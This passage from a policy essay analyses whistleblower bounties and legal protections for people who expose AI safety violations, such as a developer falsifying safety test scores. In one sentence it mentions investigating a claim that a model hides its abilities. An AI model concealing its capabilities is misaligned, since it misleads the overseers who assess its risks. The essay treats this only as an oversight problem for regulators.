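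Bantz (2026), in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, reports that people are using AI to search public data for possible fraud, and that the resulting surge in False Claims Act complaints exposes more companies to potentially false allegations. The research by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that found no rise in frivolous suits predates these tools. An AI law could reduce the problem by requiring relators to have non-public information from their work. That would exclude people who only search public data, but not raters or evaluators. It would also exclude academics who find dangers in released models, which is a real drawback, though they can usually publish their findings without a lawsuit.

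A complaint could also expose secrets. The court made Jackson's complaint public after the government declined to join. A complaint about the invented developer might describe working recipes for poison or a way around the model's safeguards. The law could require relators to put such details in a separate file that stays sealed after the rest of the complaint becomes public, and the judge could protect genuine trade secrets the same way.

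However, the developer in the example plans to release its model within weeks, and the complaint could easily still be under its initial 60-day seal by then. An AI law should therefore require the Justice Department to pass each complaint immediately to whichever agency can delay a release, if one exists.

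## Bounties paid from penalties

A bounty programme leaves the lawsuit to a government agency. Unlike a relator under the False Claims Act, the whistleblower doesn't have to show that anyone cheated the government out of money. But they can't continue the case if the agency drops it.

### When a report is worth the risk

A simple economic model compares what a person expects to gain from reporting with what they expect to lose. The person reports if

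p × s × F + m > q × L

where:

- p is the chance that the report leads to a penalty
- s is the share of the penalty that the whistleblower receives
- F is the size of the penalty
- m is the value, in money, that the person places on doing the right thing
- q is the chance of retaliation
- L is what retaliation would cost them.

California's SB 53 offers no bounty. If the state paid whistleblowers 30 per cent of the law's maximum fine of $1 million, the award would be $300,000. With a 10 per cent chance that a report led to that fine, the award's expected value would be $30,000. If the fine were instead 1 per cent of revenue, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would owe $50 million. An award of 10 to 30 per cent of that fine would be $5 million to $15 million, with an expected value of $500,000 to $1.5 million at the same 10 per cent chance.

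The table compares these rewards with the losses of three people who each have a 50 per cent chance of losing a year's pay. The US data worker's pay is the median from the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, and the other two figures are invented. The last two columns leave out m.

| Person | Year's pay | Expected loss | Net gain, $1 million fine, 30% share | Net gain, $50 million fine, 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
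| Developer's engineer | $500,000 | $250,000 | -$220,000 | $250,000 |
| US data worker | $22,620 | $11,310 | $18,690 | $488,690 |
| Overseas labeller | $4,000 | $2,000 | $28,000 | $498,000 |

With the smaller fine, the engineer would report only if doing the right thing were worth more than $220,000 to them. Some engineers have far more to lose. Beri and Baker cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and no likely bounty would make up for losing an offer like that.

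For the two data workers, the same bounty looks generous on average but is risky. Each would have a 90 per cent chance of getting no award and a 50 per cent chance of losing a year's pay. People with no savings may reasonably refuse that gamble. A rater who holds only part of the evidence also has a smaller chance of success. If that chance is 2 per cent, the expected reward falls to $6,000, which is less than the US worker's expected loss.

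If California copied the SEC's rule and paid only when sanctions exceed $1 million, a single maximum fine under SB 53 would earn the whistleblower nothing.

### How large a bounty should be

According to Beri and Baker, Yehonatan Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) concludes that the best reward rises with how much the wrongdoer expects to gain from breaking the law and how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting. Beri and Baker argue that both are unusually high in AI, because breaking a rule might give a company a lead over its rivals and news spreads quickly in a small industry. They would therefore pay more than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent unless the penalties were very large. They also warn that a very generous programme could give companies an argument against accepting audits, and suggest that starting with a few laws and adding others gradually may be better.

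The reward must stay below the penalty. If a $1 million fine produced a $1.2 million award, a company and an insider could arrange a violation, report it and split the extra $200,000.

Rewards also attract false reports. How often these succeed matters more than how many there are, because a company that risks a fine even when it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. Suppose a developer could save $12 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires, at a 30 per cent risk of a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $15 million, so the developer is better off running the tests. But if false tips create a 10 per cent risk of the same fine even for a developer that runs the tests, running them reduces the expected fine by only $10 million, and skipping them is cheaper.

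Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur argued in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2009) that the best policy depends on why people report. In the model above, m could stand for different motives. Someone who wants a clear conscience gets that benefit just by reporting, but someone who wants to stop a dangerous release benefits only if the report works. If stopping the release is worth $1 million to an engineer and the report has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, m is $100,000. A better-run agency that increased the chance to 40 per cent would raise m to $400,000 without paying the engineer more. Since most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases had moral motives, hiring competent investigators may bring in as many reports as raising the bounty.

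Little of this theory deals specifically with AI. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for the AI industry, by Wu (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, would pay people who report illegal exports of American technology, including the advanced chips used to train AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export rules with few staff. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) reported that one officer was responsible for inspections across Southeast Asia and Australasia.

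The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* offers 10 to 30 per cent of the fine collected to "any individual", including people who are not US citizens. Employment status makes no difference, so a freelancer or a subcontractor's technician in Malaysia could earn an award. The bill excludes people on certain sanctions lists and federal employees acting within their duties. Whistleblowers must submit their information under penalty of perjury. They can report anonymously but may have to give their names to collect an award. The department has 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, to open an investigation.

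The awards could be very large. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reportedly made parts for more than a million AI processors for the Chinese company Huawei, and could face a fine of over $1 billion. Grunewald calculated that an insider who reported this when half the chips had been made could have received more than $150 million. Instead, the research firm TechInsights uncovered the violation by examining a Huawei chip.

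As under the Dodd-Frank Act, a freelancer could be eligible for an award but have no clear claim if they lost a contract for reporting, because the bill's ban on retaliation applies only to employers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, introduced by Thomas Kean of New Jersey, allows an award only if the fine exceeds $1 million. The Senate text has no threshold, so for a fine of $800,000 it would allow an award of $80,000 to $240,000, while the House text would allow none. But the House text requires the department to pay an eligible whistleblower ("shall"), whereas the Senate text makes payment optional ("may"). The House text also forbids employers to impede people from contacting the department. The best version for low-paid workers would combine the Senate's lack of a threshold with the House's duty to pay.

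In both versions, fines from whistleblowers' cases would go into a fund that pays the awards and the programme's running costs. Once all outstanding awards have been paid, BIS could spend leftover money on enforcement in general. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, supports the bill but recommends removing this provision because it would give BIS a reason to seek unjust penalties.

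Another worry is that people might stage violations to earn rewards. Grunewald replies that conspirators would lose money, since a $10 million fine would return at most $3 million to them. An employee could still profit by causing an employer to break the rules, but Grunewald knew of no case of this. Staging would be easier in data work, where a rater could enter false scores and then report that the developer's safety data were false. An agency should therefore look for evidence that a superior ordered the violation, such as messages or a sudden change in many people's ratings, before it fines anyone.

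The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It was pending in the House in June (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but this Act is not among the three that *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) names.

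Even if the Act becomes law, it will do little for people who rate chatbots, because a false safety report does not break export rules. Those likely to benefit work for distributors, server makers and data centres. But the Act shows that senators from both parties will support paying contractors and foreigners for information about AI, at least when the information concerns China.

### Paying when prosecutors bring charges

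Most bounty programmes pay only after the government has collected its money. On 20 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays earlier and offers $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges. The whistleblower can still earn a larger award from another programme if the case ends in a big penalty.

Early payment is worth most to people who need money soon. To a labeller who has to borrow at 30 per cent a year, $30,000 in five years is worth about $8,000 today, so she would be better off with $10,000 now. To an engineer who can borrow at 5 per cent, the later payment is worth about $23,500 today.

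Percentage awards can come quickly too. The Justice Department's antitrust division started a rewards programme in mid-2025 and paid its first whistleblower $1 million in January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ’s Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award* (2026). The company in that case had agreed to a $3.28 million fine. A whistleblower would wait much longer if the developer fought the charges.

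The October programme covers healthcare fraud and fraud against programmes run by certain departments, including the Department of War, according to the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). If the developer in the invented example had used its false safety figure to defraud a military programme, a tip might qualify. But prosecutors would have to charge someone with a crime, and most false or careless safety claims will never lead to charges. The programme also excludes anyone who "actively" took part in the fraud. That rule might exclude the raters who changed scores on orders, although a rater who did not know what the scores were for has a good argument that they did not take part in a fraud.

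Public statements about the programme were inconsistent. Bacall (2026) reported in *DOJ flooded with thousands of fraud tips after cash incentive launch* that President Trump promised tipsters a 1 per cent commission, and that a White House official said a tip had to lead to a conviction or significant enforcement action. The department's terms mention neither the commission nor that requirement. Workers need to know which version is right when deciding whether to risk their jobs.

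In *The Joker's Wild*, Edward Baker (2026) argues that the programme largely duplicates older ones and urges whistleblowers to be wary of it. Baker concedes that the usual delay is a legitimate concern for them. The most similar older Justice Department programme requires a forfeiture of more than $1 million, so the new one offers something new to people with evidence of smaller frauds.

The US Department of Justice's new whistleblower programme has $25 million (Viviani, 2026, *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*). If all of that went on awards, it would pay for 833 of the largest or 2,500 of the smallest. Thousands of tips arrived within days, which shows that modest sums attract attention, but it will take months to learn how many of the tips were useful.

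Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* reports that experts worry companies will rush internal investigations to reach the government before a whistleblower does. Some of that pressure would be welcome in AI, because a developer that expects a rater to report a false safety figure has a reason to correct it before the release.

### Dangers that produce no penalty

The most serious problem with using bounties for AI safety is still that many dangerous practices are legal. In the model, p is zero in those cases, so raising the whistleblower's share or the fine creates no reward.

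Even when a law applies, a bounty can reward people for waiting to report. In the invented example, the manager orders raters to change their scores before the developer publishes its safety report. If the chemist goes to the state immediately and the developer corrects the figure before publishing, there may be no fine from which to pay a bounty. If the chemist waits until the report is out, the expected reward is $30,000. Someone who expects the developer to repeat the violation could also gain by waiting, since each new false statement could bring another fine.

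Competition between whistleblowers reduces this temptation. The chip bill rewards only information the government does not already have, and the size of the award depends partly on timeliness. The chemist would therefore risk losing the whole award to another rater who reported first. That risk is smaller if the chemist is the only person who knows.

Bounties paid from penalties could also be least reliable in the worst cases. A developer whose model had caused billions of dollars in damage might go bankrupt, leaving its victims and the government to compete for its remaining assets, which might not cover the award.

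Judging tips about AI takes expertise that few agencies have. An SEC investigator can often check a suspicious payment against bank records, but someone assessing a claim that a model hides its abilities may need access to the model and several weeks of testing. Outside evaluators have the right skills, but many depend on developers for access, so an agency that hired them would have to manage that conflict of interest. The agency would probably do better to employ its own testers, with a legal right to inspect the model.

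Bounties can also encourage leaks, because a whistleblower with documents is more likely to win an award than one with only a story. A rater might copy working instructions for a poison to a personal phone as proof. The chip bill generally denies awards for information that someone obtained by committing a crime, but that rule doesn't cover a lot of careless copying. An AI programme could tell whistleblowers to describe dangerous material and where the developer keeps it, and promise not to reduce their awards for not copying it.

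### Fixed awards from a fund

Most of these problems come from tying the reward to a penalty. A government could instead pay a fixed sum from a fund once its experts confirm that a tip is true and important. In the model, the expected reward would be v × A, where A is the award and v is the chance that the agency verifies the tip. An award of $100,000 with a 40 per cent chance of verification has an expected value of $40,000, more than the $30,000 from a share of SB 53's maximum fine. The whistleblower would also get the money sooner.

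This design can reward prevention. The chemist who reported before publication would receive the same sum as one who waited, and the programme could encourage early reports by reducing the award over time. It could also cover dangers that break no law, as long as the statute defined which dangers qualified, for example specific and substantial dangers to public safety that the developer had concealed or failed to address.

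Governments and companies already buy information in this way. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme can pay for information that prevents a terrorist attack, even if nobody pays a fine. Many technology companies pay outsiders "bug bounties" for finding security flaws in their products. Neither is a perfect model, because Rewards for Justice deals with plainly criminal threats and companies that run bug bounties usually want to hear about the flaws. A developer that has falsified its test results does not want the government to know.

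The main drawback of fixed awards is their cost. Paying whistleblowers a share of a penalty costs taxpayers nothing extra, while 50 fixed awards of $100,000 would cost $5 million a year, excluding the agency's staff costs. A levy on frontier developers could easily cover this, although they would presumably object to paying for reports against themselves. A fixed award also doesn't vary with how much a person has to lose, and for the engineer in the table, $40,000 is hardly better than $30,000.

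Legislators could therefore use both methods. An agency might pay a fixed award when it verifies a tip and, if the case ends in a penalty, a percentage of that penalty minus the fixed award. The Justice Department's October programme combines early and late rewards in roughly this way, though only for crimes.

### Fine-insured bounties

Under "fine-insured bounties", an idea promoted by the economist Robin Hanson, the law would set a fine for each offence and require anyone who might commit it to carry insurance against the fine, so that it could be collected even from offenders who can't pay. A private person who proved the offence would collect a bounty from the fine.

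The insurance would keep the bounty available even if the AI developer went bankrupt, and it would give the insurer a reason to watch the developer. An insurer that estimated a 2 per cent chance each year of a $50 million fine would charge at least $1 million a year. It might charge less if the developer let outside evaluators inspect its models and gave its vendors' raters a working channel for complaints.

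However, insurers price risks from past cases, and frontier AI has few. They would also have to cover deliberate wrongdoing, the kind whistleblowers most often expose. California law, for example, does not let insurers cover losses that a policyholder causes wilfully, so the state would have to make an exception. A fully insured developer might take more risks, unless the policy left it to pay part of each fine. The scheme also depends on proving an offence, so it would not address dangers that are legal.

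### Auditors and evaluators

Beri and Baker suggest that auditors, who are already paid to find problems, may not need the full reward because they have significant incentives to report wrongdoing without it. A bounty might also tempt an auditor to keep a problem from the client, let it grow and then report it to the government for the money.

The U.S. Senate text deals with this by barring awards for information that someone obtained as an employee of a firm conducting "compliance or internal audits" for the violator. The bar does not apply if the person reasonably believed that a report was necessary to prevent significant financial harm or that the company was obstructing an investigation. It also lifts 120 days after the person gives the information to a supervisor or a senior compliance officer.

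These rules would need changes to suit AI. The exception for financial harm should also cover death and serious injury. A wait of 120 days is too long when a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, so the period should end before any release. The law should also say that rating answers is not auditing. Otherwise, a developer could argue that a vendor's quality reviewer, who checks thousands of ratings against written guidelines, was doing compliance work and should get no bounty.

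METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment for its risk assessments, and a multimillion-dollar bounty could make its criticism look self-interested. Evaluators could solve this by publishing a rule that their staff will decline awards or give them away. Banning awards to their staff would be unnecessary, and it would also penalise anyone who lost a job for reporting something the organisation preferred to ignore.

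### Equal terms for vendors' staff

The theory provides one argument for paying vendors' staff smaller bounties. If the best reward rises with the whistleblower's personal loss, a labeller who stands to lose $4,000 needs a smaller bounty than an engineer who stands to lose $500,000. A large award could also tempt poorly paid workers to invent evidence, since $300,000 is 75 years' pay for the labeller in the table.

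Offering vendors' staff the same rewards as developers' employees is still the better policy. Proof of a falsified safety test is equally useful to the agency whoever supplies it. Lower rewards for vendors' staff would also give developers a reason to send their most sensitive work to the people with the least to gain from reporting it. The agency can guard against false reports by checking a rater's story against the platform's records before it pays, even if the rater is in Nairobi and may not be worried by the threat of a US perjury charge.

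Wider eligibility also makes a cover-up harder to maintain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines whistleblower programmes as one of six ways to check compliance with AI rules. It describes them as relatively simple and ready to use, but of uncertain effectiveness, because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose five employees and 20 outside raters know about falsified scores, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting without a bounty and a 10 per cent chance with one. If only the employees can earn it, there is a 21 per cent chance that nobody reports. If everyone can, that falls to 7 per cent. The real difference could be smaller, because raters at one vendor all fear losing the contract and may all stay silent.

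Equal treatment should extend to the rules on joint reports and on whistleblowers who took part in the misconduct. The U.S. Senate text splits an award equally among people who report together, so a rater who reported with an engineer would get half. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets the department divide the award, and it might give most of the money to the person with the more impressive documents. An AI law should bar a manager who planned false ratings from receiving an award, but not the raters who followed the manager's order, since they may be the only people who can prove the manager gave it.

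Vendors' staff may also need help that AI developers' own employees do not. The agency should be willing to investigate a tip that names only "the client", since many raters don't know who the client is. It could pay part of a fixed award as soon as it verified the rater's account, before it had identified everyone responsible. Beri and Baker also recommend an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. For whistleblowers abroad, they recommend S visas, which let certain informants enter the United States.
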